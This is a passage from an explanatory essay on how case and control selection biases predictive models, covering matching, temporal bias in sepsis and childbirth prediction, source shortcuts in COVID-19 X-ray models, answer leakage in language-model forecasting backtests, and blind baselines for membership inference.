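A likely explanation is *leakage*, in which information about the test patients gets into the training data. Leakage would help a random forest far more than a logistic regression with a few dozen predictors, because the forest can memorise individual patients and the regression mostly cannot. The published set sizes support this explanation. The Swiss cohort contains 1,858 stays with sepsis, of which 1,688 were in the original training set and 170 in the test set. Taking all 1,858 with ten controls each gives 20,438 stays, and 90% of that is 18,394, the size of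 the undersampled training set. The same calculation gives the corresponding set sizes in the other two cohorts.

The researchers therefore appear to have undersampled each whole cohort, including the test patients, and then split it again. If the new split was random, about nine in ten of the test patients with sepsis would also have been in the training data. The forest flagged 90% of the hours with sepsis in the Swiss test set and raised almost no false alarms.

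Leakage cannot explain the matched models' poor AUCs, which were often around or below 0.50 even though two dozen measurements still differed between the groups. The time-aligned Swiss set with ten controls per case also has 18,394 stays, so those models should have benefited from the same leak. Matching can make a model less accurate, as the invented example shows, but models with this much information left should beat chance. An error in preparing the matched data may be partly responsible. Until someone repeats the experiment with a clean split, the decline in the number of significant measurements is the more trustworthy finding.

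### Why researchers match

Matching makes good use of a limited number of controls. In the invented population, the standard error of the symptom's coefficient is 0.115 with the 2,120 matched controls and 0.134 with 2,120 controls drawn at random. Random sampling would need about 5,500 controls to be as precise as matching. Three quarters of the cases are old but only a fifth of the controls in the population, so random sampling wastes most of its controls on the young. The saving is considerable if each control needs an expensive laboratory test.

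Matching does not always make the estimate more precise. In one worked example from Mansournia and colleagues, exposure to a risk factor doubles the odds of disease at each age. Matching slightly narrows the 95% confidence interval for this odds ratio, from 1.38–2.89 to 1.42–2.81. In another example, with a stronger exposure effect and a weaker effect of age, matching makes the estimate very slightly less precise. Searching for matched controls also takes time and money that could be spent on recruiting more controls.

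The argument for matching is strongest when a study aims to measure what causes a disease. Mansournia and colleagues point out that most cancers become far more common with age, so a study that did not match on age would mostly compare old cases with young controls. Few cases and controls would be close in age, so the estimated effect of an exposure would depend heavily on the assumed relationship between age and risk. Matching on age makes the two groups overlap in age. Mansournia and colleagues advise matching only on a few strong confounders, often just age and sex.

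Researchers building predictive models sometimes match for a different reason, to keep the model from scoring well on easy comparisons. *An Improved Multi-Output Gaussian Process RNN with Real-Time Validation* (2017) matched each hospital stay with sepsis to four without it, choosing stays of similar length and patients with similar baseline characteristics, to make the learning problem harder and the model more general. The four-to-one ratio roughly preserved the actual sepsis rate of around 20%, so matching does not have to over-represent the outcome. The paper also changed when the model made its prediction for each control. That new timing is at least part of the reason for the drastic drop in performance that *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* (2021) describes after the change of design.

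### Does matching remove confounding?

Epidemiologists often match to reduce confounding by variables such as age, but statisticians disagree about whether matching can remove it in a case-control study.

The main example in Mansournia and colleagues is a population in which an exposure doubles the odds of disease at every age. Young people have the exposure more often but the disease less often, so an analysis that ignores age finds an odds ratio of 0.86, and the exposure looks protective. After matching on age, the same analysis finds 1.68. Including age in the analysis gives the correct odds ratio of 2 with or without matching.

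Mansournia and colleagues regard confounding as a fact about causes in the population, which sampling cannot remove. They argue that matching adds selection bias to the original confounding, because age and disease now jointly determine who enters the study, and that the 1.68 reflects both. Wan, Sutcliffe and colleagues (2024), in *Does matching introduce confounding or selection bias into the matched case-control design?*, disagree about studies that match each case individually and exactly. They argue that the selection effect there completely cancels the original confounding, but leaves a residual selection effect that again links age to the outcome.

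Both groups conclude that the analysis must include the matching variables, so a developer does not need to settle the dispute. In the invented population, the symptom's odds ratio without age in the model is 6.1 in the population as a whole and 3.9 in the matched sample. With age in the model, it is 4 in both. A developer who trains on matched data should therefore keep age in the model during training, even though its fitted coefficient is meaningless until the offset corrects it.

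The traditional method for matched data is *conditional logistic regression*, which compares people only with others in the same matched set. If a set contains one case, the method uses the probability that this person, and not one of the controls, would be the case:

P = e^(β·x of the case) / sum of e^(β·x) over everyone in the set

Here x stands for a person's predictor values and β for the coefficients. Training chooses the β that maximizes the probability of the actual cases across all the sets. The intercept and the age term are the same for everyone in a set, so they cancel from the numerator and denominator. If only one person in a set of six has the symptom and the odds ratio is 4, that person is the case with probability 4 / (4 + 5), or 44%, compared with 17% for a random guess.

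Because age cancels, conditional logistic regression estimates no age coefficient, so it avoids the wrong sign but also can't recover the effect of age. It also estimates no intercept, so it doesn't give a person's risk. Used to rank the invented population, it would order people by symptom alone and reach an AUC of 0.67. It is therefore more useful to an epidemiologist estimating the symptom's odds ratio than to a clinic deciding whom to call in.

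Mansournia and colleagues add that sets with identical matching values should usually form one larger group, because keeping them apart adds noise without reducing bias. The invented sample would then have one group for the young and one for the old.

### How much a new marker adds

Medical researchers often want to know whether a new marker, such as a protein in the blood, improves on the predictors doctors already have. In the invented population, where age is the existing predictor and the symptom is the new marker, matching on age exaggerates the symptom's contribution, even though it seems a natural way to isolate it.

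| Predictors in the model | AUC in the population | AUC in the matched sample |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Symptom | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Age and symptom | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Gain from adding the symptom to age | 0.04 | 0.15 |

In the matched sample, the symptom alone looks slightly less predictive than it is, because its correlation with age no longer helps it predict the outcome. Its gain over age looks about three and a half times as large as it is, because age now predicts no better than chance and almost any predictor would improve on it.

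*Matching in studies of classification accuracy* (Janes and Pepe, 2008) showed that an unadjusted measure of a marker's accuracy can be biased in a matched study, and that matching makes it much harder to estimate what the marker adds. *Biases introduced by choosing controls to match risk factors of cases* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2012) measured these errors in simulated data and in data on critically ill patients. Matching made the markers look worse on their own than they were and exaggerated their added value by a factor of 2 to 10. In some examples it reversed the ranking of two markers, so a research group could have dropped the better one. The errors were especially large for markers that correlated strongly with the matching variables.

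Like the offset, the remedy in the 2012 paper supplements the matched data with information about the risk factors in the whole population. With such a correction, matching can be a sensible choice even for this purpose. Janes and Pepe found that in many settings matching is the most efficient way to select people by their existing predictors. In simulations in *Estimating improvement in prediction with matched case-control designs* (Bansal and Pepe, 2013), matching made most measures of added value more precise but some less precise, and the benefit shrank as the number of controls per case grew.

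Researchers still match patients before measuring a marker's accuracy. *Clinical Comparator Dependence of Inflammatory and Hematologic Biomarker Discrimination for Sepsis* (2026) matched emergency patients on age, sex, race, insurance status and four chronic conditions before testing how well blood markers separated sepsis from other illnesses. Accuracy in such a sample describes how well a marker performs among otherwise similar patients. That is a legitimate thing to measure, and it is why a matched test set can help diagnose which predictors a model uses. But a hospital that applied the marker to every patient who arrived could see quite different accuracy.

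*The Dutch Early-Stage Melanoma (D-ESMEL) study* (2025) uses two samples. Its researchers look for new markers of spreading skin cancer in a matched set, where a marker cannot predict spread merely by correlating with the known signs of an advanced tumour. They then use a separate random sample from the whole country, in which the known signs keep their full predictive value, to build the model that predicts patients' actual risks.

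## Choosing when cases are observed

A patient's record changes from month to month, so researchers who have chosen their cases and controls must also choose when to observe each one. Many pick the date by counting back from the outcome. They might take cancer patients' records as they stood three months before diagnosis, compare them with healthy people's records from similar dates, and report that their model detects cancer three months ahead. A doctor cannot choose when to run the model this way, because nobody knows in advance which patients are three months from a diagnosis.

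Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal bias in case-control design*, call this problem *temporal bias*. They argue that future cases start out among the controls and gradually diverge from them until the outcome occurs. Observing every case at the same distance from the outcome captures only one part of this process, usually a late one, when cases look least like controls. Their historical example is Lyme disease, which begins with a tick bite, followed by a ring-shaped rash and then arthritis. The researchers who first described it, in 1976, studied only patients who already had arthritis. They connected the arthritis to the rash but not to the bite, so a doctor who relied on their findings would have missed the disease in someone with a fresh bite.

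### How late signs gain weight

Suppose a clinic wants to predict which visitors will receive a cancer diagnosis within two years. At any time, 2% of healthy people have unexplained weight loss. So do 2% of future patients until the last three months before diagnosis, when the rate jumps to 40%. At every stage, 20% of future patients have a family history of the cancer, compared with 10% of everyone else. One team trains a logistic regression on cases observed one month before diagnosis, and another trains one on cases observed in a random month of the two years before diagnosis.

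| | One month before diagnosis | Random month in the two years before |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with weight loss | 40% | 6.75% |
| Controls with weight loss | 2% | 2% |
| Odds ratio for weight loss | 33 | 3.5 |
| Odds ratio for family history | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The one-month model relies far too heavily on weight loss, and it also lowers its estimate of risk too much when weight loss is absent. In its sample, having no weight loss cuts the odds of cancer by 39%, compared with only 5% in the random-month sample. Most future patients who visit the clinic have not lost weight yet, so the one-month model underestimates their risk.

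Over-representing cases, as described earlier, changes how many cases the sample contains but not what they look like. Counting back changes what they look like. If future patients visit the clinic at random times, then

P(x | case, in use) = average over t of P(x | case, t months before diagnosis)

where x again stands for the predictor values. The one-month sample contains only the t = 1 term. Correcting the intercept cannot restore the other terms. Nor can the weights that undo matching, because the sampling fraction is zero for every month the researchers left out. They have to go back to the records and observe the cases in those months.

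Some late signs are proxies for a doctor's suspicion, such as new test orders, extra visits and referrals to specialists. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* warns that a model can perform well by detecting this activity instead of the disease's early biological signs. In *Robust Predictions with Observational Data*, Yuan (2020) uses the term "knowledge parasitism" for a model's reliance on clinicians' decisions, which makes the model less likely to reveal anything they do not already suspect. These proxies presumably cluster shortly before diagnosis, so observing cases a short time before diagnosis gives them extra weight. Leaving a gap of several months between the last usable record and the diagnosis removes some of them, but if the gap is the same for everyone, the sample still covers only one part of the path to diagnosis.

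### Predicting childbirth

Yuan and colleagues used childbirth to demonstrate temporal bias because the timing of pregnancy is well known. From a US insurer's 2015 records, they selected 30,000 women who gave birth between February and December and matched them on age and ZIP code to 30,000 women who did not give birth that year. For the case-control data, they took one month of records from three months before the delivery, or before a matched date for the controls. For the cohort data, they took every woman's records from January.

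The researchers trained a recurrent neural network, which processed the medical codes in sequence, and a logistic regression, which used only whether each code was present. They compared three combinations of training and test data.

| Training records | Test records | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before delivery | Three months before delivery | Highest |
| Three months before delivery | January | Collapsed |
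| January | January | Intermediate |

Much of the collapse came from missed births. In January, most women who would give birth in October to December were not yet pregnant or had only just conceived. The case-control models confidently classified them as controls because their records showed no signs of pregnancy. The models trained on January records gave them more uncertain scores, which is appropriate when records contain little information.

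The intermediate AUC partly reflects how hard the realistic task is. If births were spread evenly from February to December, a model that identified every woman due by September but could do no better than chance on the rest would have an AUC of only about 0.86.

The neural network outperformed logistic regression when training and test records both came from three months before delivery, but did worse when the test records came from January. Yuan and colleagues do not isolate the reason. The network probably did worse because it had learned more detailed patterns from the sixth month of pregnancy, such as the order of routine tests. In January, the women were at many different stages of pregnancy, so those patterns often did not apply. Logistic regression ignored the order of events, so it had less opportunity to specialise. More records from the same window would probably not have helped,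 because they would have contained the same patterns.

Childbirth is an extreme example, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, because pregnancy starts abruptly. For a disease that develops over many years, records from three months and twelve months before diagnosis may look much more alike, so the loss could be smaller.

### A blood protein and olive oil

Temporal bias can also distort the measured association between a single predictor and an outcome. INTERHEART, an international study of heart attacks, measured a blood protein called lipoprotein(a) when patients arrived at hospital. A later analysis of its data examined the protein as a predictor of future heart attacks. Yuan and colleagues simulated what the association would have been if researchers had measured the protein at a random time before the heart attack. They gave each simulated patient a healthy starting level and a level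 at the time of the heart attack, joined the two with a curve, and picked a random point along it.

With gradual curves, the association shrank to between 17% and 64% of its original size, depending on the curve's shape and starting level. It stayed close to its original size only when the protein jumped to its final level almost at the start and remained there.

These figures assume that lipoprotein(a) rises before a heart attack. If a person's level were fixed by inheritance, there would be no rise and no temporal bias. Yuan and colleagues therefore also examined 7,128 hospital patients with more than one test. The average standard deviation between tests of the same person was 12.2 mg/dl, compared with a mean level of 49.4 mg/dl. The association ranged from 52% to 137% of what random timing would have given, depending on whether the researchers favoured low or high readings among the heart-attack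 patients. The choice of reading clearly matters, but fluctuation between tests is not evidence of a steady rise before heart attacks, so the simulations show only how large the bias could be.

In the olive-oil example, a Spanish study asked people about their diet over the past year and found fewer heart attacks among the heaviest consumers of olive oil. An Italian study covering two years failed to replicate this. Yuan and colleagues simulated each case-control design 200 times with data from the Nurses' Health Study, a long-running American study, using 3,188 people who had heart attacks and 94,893 who did not. With a one-year lookback, the simulated studies found a protective association. With a two-year lookback, only 41% found a statistically significant one, so two competent teams could easily have reached different conclusions.

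Yuan and colleagues attribute the protective effect to the method rather than to olive oil. The simulations support only the weaker conclusion that the result depends on the lookback period, because a real benefit that came mainly from recent consumption would also appear to weaken as the period grew longer.

### Scoring a sepsis model

The choice of observation time also affects the evaluation of a finished model. Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, trained a neural network on American intensive-care records and applied it unchanged to 40,132 stays in Berlin, of which 10.3% involved sepsis. The model produced a score every hour. The researchers evaluated these scores in three ways:

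- *Fixed-horizon evaluation* uses one score per patient, here from six hours before the onset of sepsis.
- *Peak-score evaluation* uses each patient's highest score before onset.
- *Continuous evaluation* uses every hourly score and counts an hour as positive if sepsis begins within the next six hours.

Patients without sepsis have no onset to count back from. A simple solution is to count back from the end of their stay, or from the seventh day if they stay longer. Another is *onset matching*, which pairs each control with a patient who developed sepsis and ends the control's record after the same number of hours in intensive care as the matched patient had spent there at onset.

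| Evaluation | AUC in Berlin without onset matching | Change with onset matching, US test data | Change with onset matching, Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-horizon | 0.61 | −0.14 | Minimal |
| Peak-score | About 0.67 | +0.04 | +0.08 |
| Continuous | 0.67 | −0.06 | Minimal |

Without onset matching, length of stay acts as a hidden predictor. Fixed-horizon evaluation compares patients about to develop sepsis with patients about to leave intensive care. The latter are usually stable, so the model's score rises when it recognises patients who are ready for discharge. This probably explains why onset matching lowered the fixed-horizon AUC so much in the American data.

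In peak-score evaluation, a longer record gives the model more chances to produce a high score by luck. The median length of stay in the American data was 0.8 days (about 19 hours) for patients with sepsis and 1.7 days (about 41 hours) for controls. If random noise independently pushed 1% of hourly scores above the alarm threshold, there would be a false alarm in 17% of 19-hour records and 34% of 41-hour records. Controls would then look sicker merely because the model scored them more often. Matching the record lengths removes this bias and raises the AUC.

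In Berlin, however, patients with sepsis stayed longer than the others (median 2.0 days versus 1.0 day). The explanation that Do and colleagues give for the 0.08 increase therefore works there only if much of the stay came after the onset of sepsis.

They recommend continuous evaluation without onset matching, because hospitals monitor patients from admission to discharge. This is a sensible way to estimate performance in routine use, but the easy hours before discharge raise the AUC. A hospital that mainly wants to distinguish between seriously ill patients would learn more from comparing patients at similar points in their stays.

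Do and colleagues also tested predictions up to 100 hours before onset, when few signs specific to sepsis should be present. The model's performance fell towards chance in Berlin but stayed higher in the American data. They suggest that the model may have learned general signs of poor health or patterns particular to the American hospital. Testing such early predictions is a useful check for proxies, since a model that seems to predict an acute illness several days too early is probably detecting something else.

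### Ways to avoid temporal bias

Researchers can keep a case-control design but use a *randomised lookback*, observing each case at a different random time before the outcome. In the weight-loss example, this gives the correct odds ratio of 3.5. According to Yuan and colleagues, the longest lookback plus the period of records used must exceed the time it takes to go from healthy to ill. Researchers therefore need long records for the cases and some idea of how long the disease takes to develop, which they may not know. The model's test score will also usually fall, because many cases are now observed when they looked healthy.

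Another solution is *person-time sampling*, which divides each person's history into days, weeks or months and treats each one as a separate prediction. *A local outpatient practice-level prediction model for short-term psychiatric emergency presentation* takes a snapshot of the record for each day a patient saw a health-care provider, using only earlier data as predictors. These are days when a clinic could plausibly run the model. However, snapshots of one patient resemble each other, so 10,000 snapshots contain less information than 10,000 patients. To prevent leakage, researchers must also keep all of a patient's snapshots in either the training data or the test data, as the psychiatric study did.

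The easiest design to reproduce when a model is in use is to follow everyone forward from a *fixed date*, such as 1 January, a particular birthday or the day of a hospital admission. The time from that date to the outcome will still vary between cases, but it also varies among the people a clinic sees on that date. For rare diseases, such as the gastrointestinal cancer described at the beginning, this design requires a very large population. If some measurements are expensive, researchers can define the cohort first and then keep only a random sample of its controls.

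Researchers at one US hospital compared two ways of selecting admissions for a model that predicts death within a year. Counting back from death or the last contact left 23,579 admissions for developing and testing the model, while following patients forward from admission left 92,148. The two models had similar AUCs when each was tested on held-out data selected in the same way as its training data. On admissions from a later year, the forward model had an AUC of 0.88 and the backward model 0.83. The forward model had far more training data, which accounts for an unknown part of the difference.

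If the records do not allow any of these designs, researchers can at least test the model at several intervals before the outcome. *Artificial intelligence methods applied to longitudinal data from electronic health records*, a review of cancer prediction, rarely found such tests.

### Forecasting questions written after the event

Researchers who test language models on forecasting face the same problem. Waiting for events can take months or years, so they often use *backtesting*, in which a model answers questions about past events as if they had not yet happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how the selection of these questions can reveal the answers.

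Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question is in a set of already resolved questions in 2025, the answer must be no. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one benchmark had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of those in another were trivial for the same kind of reason.

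*Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) describes a similar problem in data from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. Grouping questions by how long the event actually took creates a "surprisingly early bias", because events that have already happened include a disproportionate number that came sooner than expected. The researchers excluded 35 events to remove this bias. Forecasters could not know how far away an event was when they made their predictions, just as a doctor cannot know how far a patient is from a diagnosis.

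The wording of a question can also contain information from after the event. Some researchers use language models to write questions from news reports, which mostly describe things that happened. One benchmark included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a specific block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask this in advance, so the detail suggests the answer is yes.

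To measure such shortcuts, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to answer questions without access to news. On four-choice questions from that benchmark, it was up to 80% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and Manifold, another forecasting website, it reached only 55% and 59%, where guessing gets 50%. The questions on these sites, which people ask before the outcome is known, seem to contain far fewer shortcuts. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved these flaws inflated published claims about forecasting ability.

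Training on questions that contain their own answers can make a model worse. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, generated about 745,000 candidate questions from news articles. Over 40% of the questions that passed the initial selection contained the answer. Training a model on 30,000 unfiltered questions made it worse at forecasting, which the researchers tentatively attribute to shortcut learning. After they removed the leaked answers, training improved the model. Applying all their filters produced better results with 10,000 questions, but the final dataset retained 7% of the original candidates.

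Chandak and colleagues use open-ended questions, which avoid the tendency towards "yes" but can still contain hints about the future. One asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025, which implies that someone will be.

For backtesting, Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be verified by the evaluation date. This is like following a whole cohort to a fixed date, and it leaves fewer questions. Researchers can also generate many questions automatically. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes 1,499 questions generated this way, and the share that resolved to yes was close to the roughly 30% on Metaculus. A manual check of 100 questions found four errors in the automated answers. But if researchers generate the questions before the events, they still have to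 wait for the outcomes.

*Hindcast* (2026) avoids waiting for outcomes by replaying prediction-market questions that have already resolved. The model can search only an archive of Reddit posts from before each forecast date. A fixed archive is safer than a search engine's date filter because web pages can change after their listed publication date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) audited about 390 resolved questions and found that for 41% of them, Google's date filter returned a page that directly revealed the answer.

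An archive cannot remove what a model learned during training. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) concluded that telling a model to ignore its later knowledge is no substitute for real ignorance. Many researchers instead compare a model's performance before and after its *training cutoff*, the date at which its training data end. Better performance on earlier questions supposedly shows that the model remembers the answers.

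In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs. Four still did better on the earlier questions, probably because a model legitimately knows more about the period close to its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie prove that evaluators cannot distinguish this advantage from memorised answers using forecasts and outcomes alone. They recommend adding an outside reference, such as a similar model that could not have seen the answers.

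## Taking cases and controls from different places

When a disease is new or rare, a single hospital may not have enough cases, so researchers often take the cases from one collection and the controls from another. The two collections will usually differ in ways unrelated to the disease, such as the make of scanner, the file format or the typical age of the patients. In the combined sample, each of these differences predicts the outcome.

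### How a trace of the source becomes a predictor

Suppose the 424 cases in the invented population come from a specialist clinic and 1,000 random controls come from a general practice. A printed mark appears on 95% of the clinic's records and 5% of the practice's, whatever the person's age or symptoms. The odds of having the mark are 19 to 1 among cases and 1 to 19 among controls, so in this sample the mark multiplies the odds of disease by 19 × 19, or 361. A logistic regression arrives at

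log-odds = −5.25 + 2.30 × old + 1.39 × symptom + 5.89 × mark

Age and the symptom keep their correct coefficients, but the mark outweighs both combined. The effect on the AUC depends on where the model is tested.

| Test records | AUC with the mark | AUC without the mark |
|---|---|---|
| New records from the same two sources | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Records where half of all people have the mark, sick or not | 0.66 | 0.82 |
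| Records where everyone has the mark | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The shortcut looks like a large improvement on a held-out test set from the same two sources. Testing at a single hospital that marks every record would not reveal the problem in the AUC either, because the mark raises every score equally. But the predicted risks would be far too high. A young person without the symptom would get a risk of 65%, when the true figure is 0.1%.

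The offset that undoes matching cannot correct this sample, because calculating it requires the control sampling fraction at each source, and that fraction is zero at the clinic. Correcting the sample requires collecting controls from the clinic.

### A formal definition of a shortcut

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, define shortcuts by comparing two populations, one that supplies the training data and one in which people use the model. They split the input into a core part and a spurious part. If y is the outcome, the split must satisfy two conditions:

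in training: P(y | core, spurious) ≠ P(y | core)

in use: P(y | core, spurious) = P(y | core)

The spurious part adds information about the outcome that the core part lacks during training, but not once the model is in use. Shortcut learning is when a model relies on the spurious part. In the example above, age and the symptom are the core part, and the printed mark is the spurious part.

Under this definition, a predictor is a shortcut only relative to a particular sample and a particular use. Proxies are not shortcuts, because they still predict the outcome in use. The second condition is strict. Many traces of a source lose most of their predictive value in use but keep a little, so real predictors often combine a part that stops predicting with a part that continues to.

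Tanaka and colleagues apply the definition to programs that search for the lowest value of a mathematical function. Different search algorithms suit different functions, so researchers train models to predict which algorithm will work best, using measurements of a few hundred sampled points. Some algorithms use only the order of the values they find. Stretching the values without changing their order doesn't affect how these algorithms behave, but it changes many of the measurements. If a model predicts worse after the stretching, which the researchers call the Rubber Ruler Test, it must have relied on information that the algorithms don't use.

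A neural network was trained to predict how often one order-based algorithm would beat another, using 2,400 variants of 24 standard functions. It was tested on 240 other variants of the same functions and scored by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

| Measurements available to the model | R² on original test functions | R² after stretching |
|---|---|---|
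| All 59 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Only the 36 that stretching cannot change | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Computed from the ranks of the values | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Although the model with all 59 measurements had the 36 stable ones, it still relied on the other 23. Giving a model both the rank-based and the value-based measurements did not help much either, and its R² after stretching was at most 0.25. Adding stretched examples to the training data raised the R² to 0.69.

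The 24 functions are similar to hospitals here. Since the test functions were variants of the training functions, a model could do well by identifying the function. Tanaka and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for the result is limited. It comes from one pair of algorithms on ten-dimensional problems, and the comparison with the stable measurements becomes inconclusive when the choice of functions is treated as random. On entirely new functions, every model they tried did worse than guessing the average.

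### Why networks favour what is easy to extract

An ideal learner would weight each predictor by the information it adds. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) showed that neural networks depart from this ideal in a consistent direction. The paper distinguishes a predictor's *predictivity* (how reliably it indicates the label) from its *availability* (how easily a model can extract it from the input).

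To vary a predictor's availability separately from its informativeness, the researchers generated artificial data from two hidden numbers, a core predictor that indicated the right class 90% of the time and a shortcut that was usually less reliable. They multiplied each number by a scale factor, spread it across 100 input values and added the results. A larger factor made a predictor more available without making it more informative. They then compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data.

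When the two predictors were equally reliable, networks relied more on the one with the larger scale. If the difference in scale was big enough, they relied more on it even when it was less reliable, as with a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the scale of the core predictor. This bias toward the larger-scale predictor was stronger in deeper networks. Linear models had relatively little of it, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

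Part of the reason is probably that training changes each of a network's weights in proportion to the size of the input it multiplies, so the network learns the predictor with larger values faster. Once that predictor is enough to classify most examples correctly, little error remains to drive learning about the other one. In a linear model, further training can correct the imbalance because there is only one best solution.

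Hermann and colleagues also derived the bias mathematically for a very wide network with one hidden layer. Let *a* be a predictor's scale and μ the distance of each class's average from the midpoint between the classes, in standard deviations. The network is more sensitive to the predictor with the larger product *a* × μ. A predictor that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04, so the network would be more sensitive to the less accurate predictor if its scale were more than about 24% larger. The derivation relies on several approximations, and the difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative of their measure, so it is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

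In images, a feature can be more available simply because it covers more pixels. When the researchers drew a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class, a standard image network favoured the larger shape even when its colour was less reliable. They found a similar pattern in Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pictured against land or water. The bird itself indicated the label 99% of the time, but as the background became more predictive, the network's errors on birds with mismatched backgrounds rose much faster than an optimal classifier's. Shrinking the background or removing its colour reduced these errors.

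Availability and predictivity are harder to separate in natural data. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a shortcut rose with its correlation with the label. In Waterbirds, where most of the birds are land birds, this imbalance acted as a second shortcut, and the measure could not detect a shortcut that the network learned later than another one. A developer therefore cannot rely on a single availability score to identify every shortcut a network might exploit.

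When cases and controls come from different places, a trace of the source is often easy to extract and almost perfectly predictive, so even an ideal learner would use it. Networks are also biased towards available predictors, and may therefore make too little use of the signs of disease that they would need when the trace disappears.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups reported neural networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. They usually took their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt this kind of model and examined what it had learned.

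They assembled two datasets. The first imitated those in the published studies, and the second was meant to be a better case, with positives and negatives from the same region of Spain.

| Dataset | Class | Source | X-rays | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Negative | One US hospital | 112,120 | 30,805 |
| I | Positive | Figures in publications and other online sources | 408 | 262 |
| II | Negative | One hospital in Valencia | 96,270 | 63,939 |
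| II | Positive | Several hospitals in the same regional system | 1,596 | 1,015 |

The networks trained on Dataset I performed very well on held-out images from Dataset I but lost half their predictive performance on Dataset II. Training on Dataset II was not much safer, since those networks also did much worse on Dataset I. The positives and negatives in Dataset II still came from different periods and partly from different hospitals.

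Differences in how the two datasets define the task could also explain the drop, since images in scientific publications probably show more obvious disease than those of people who merely tested positive. The researchers therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting them as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19, and the drop remained. It also remained with simpler models, including a logistic regression on features from an existing network. That fits the printed-mark example, where a linear model relied on the mark because it was the best predictor in the sample.

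To see which traces mattered, the researchers edited individual images. X-rays usually carry a small letter marking the left or right side of the body, and the letter's style differed between the collections. Swapping the letters between one positive and one negative image raised the negative image's log-odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and lowered the positive image's log-odds by 5.63. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. In another image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the positive images, raised the log-odds by 6.57. These are single examples, so they show that the networks could rely heavily on such details, but not how heavily they did on average.

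The networks relied partly on the lungs. Maps of the most influential regions sometimes highlighted the lung fields, and a separate network trained to turn COVID-19-negative images into positive ones made the lungs more opaque, as the disease does. But it also changed the letters and the image borders.

Some shortcuts can still work on data from a new hospital. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a model that recognises sex will look accurate in both without detecting the disease. DeGrave and colleagues therefore conclude that less than half of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19, and they warn that an external test alone may not reveal this. Their edited images support the warning, but aren't enough to calculate the exact share.

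Methods that train a model to ignore the source do not help here. Janizek explains in a 2021 account from the University of Washington's Allen School, where the researchers worked, that such methods fail when the source and the diagnosis are perfectly associated. A model that discarded everything related to the source would also discard everything related to the diagnosis. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advise each institution to collect both positive and negative images.

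### Guessing what was in the training data

*Membership inference* is the task of determining whether a model's training data included a particular text or image. People use it, for example, to look for copyrighted books or to check whether a model has already seen the questions in a test. Members of the training data are the cases and non-members are the controls. Most methods, known as attacks, use the model's responses and assume that a model handles text it has seen differently from new text.

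The cleanest way to test a membership inference attack is to set aside a random part of the dataset before training and use it as the non-members. Many large models have no such set, so researchers have collected non-members afterwards, often using texts from after the model's training data ended. In that case, anything that reveals a text's date also reveals whether it is a member.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, measured how well members can be told from non-members without consulting the model. One of their simple "blind" methods searched for dates in the text, another classified texts only by which words occurred, and a third searched for rare words or phrases that were much more common among members. They compared these methods with the best published attack on each of eight benchmarks. "Members found at 1%"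 below is the share of members that a method identifies while wrongly flagging 1% of the non-members, so guessing would find 1%.

| Benchmark | Members and non-members | Measure | Best attack | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 and after 2022 | Members found at 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books that GPT-3 had memorised and books first published in or after 2023 | AUC | 0.88 | 0.91 |
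| Temporal Wiki | Wikipedia text from before March 2020 and after August 2023 | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | Research papers from before July 2020 and later | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all vs one month | All earlier papers and those from March 2023 | Members found at 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month each | Papers from February 2023 and March 2023 | Members found at 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
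| LAION-MI | Captions mostly in English and captions translated into English | Members found at 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg | Old books added to a website before and after February 2019 | Members found at 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |

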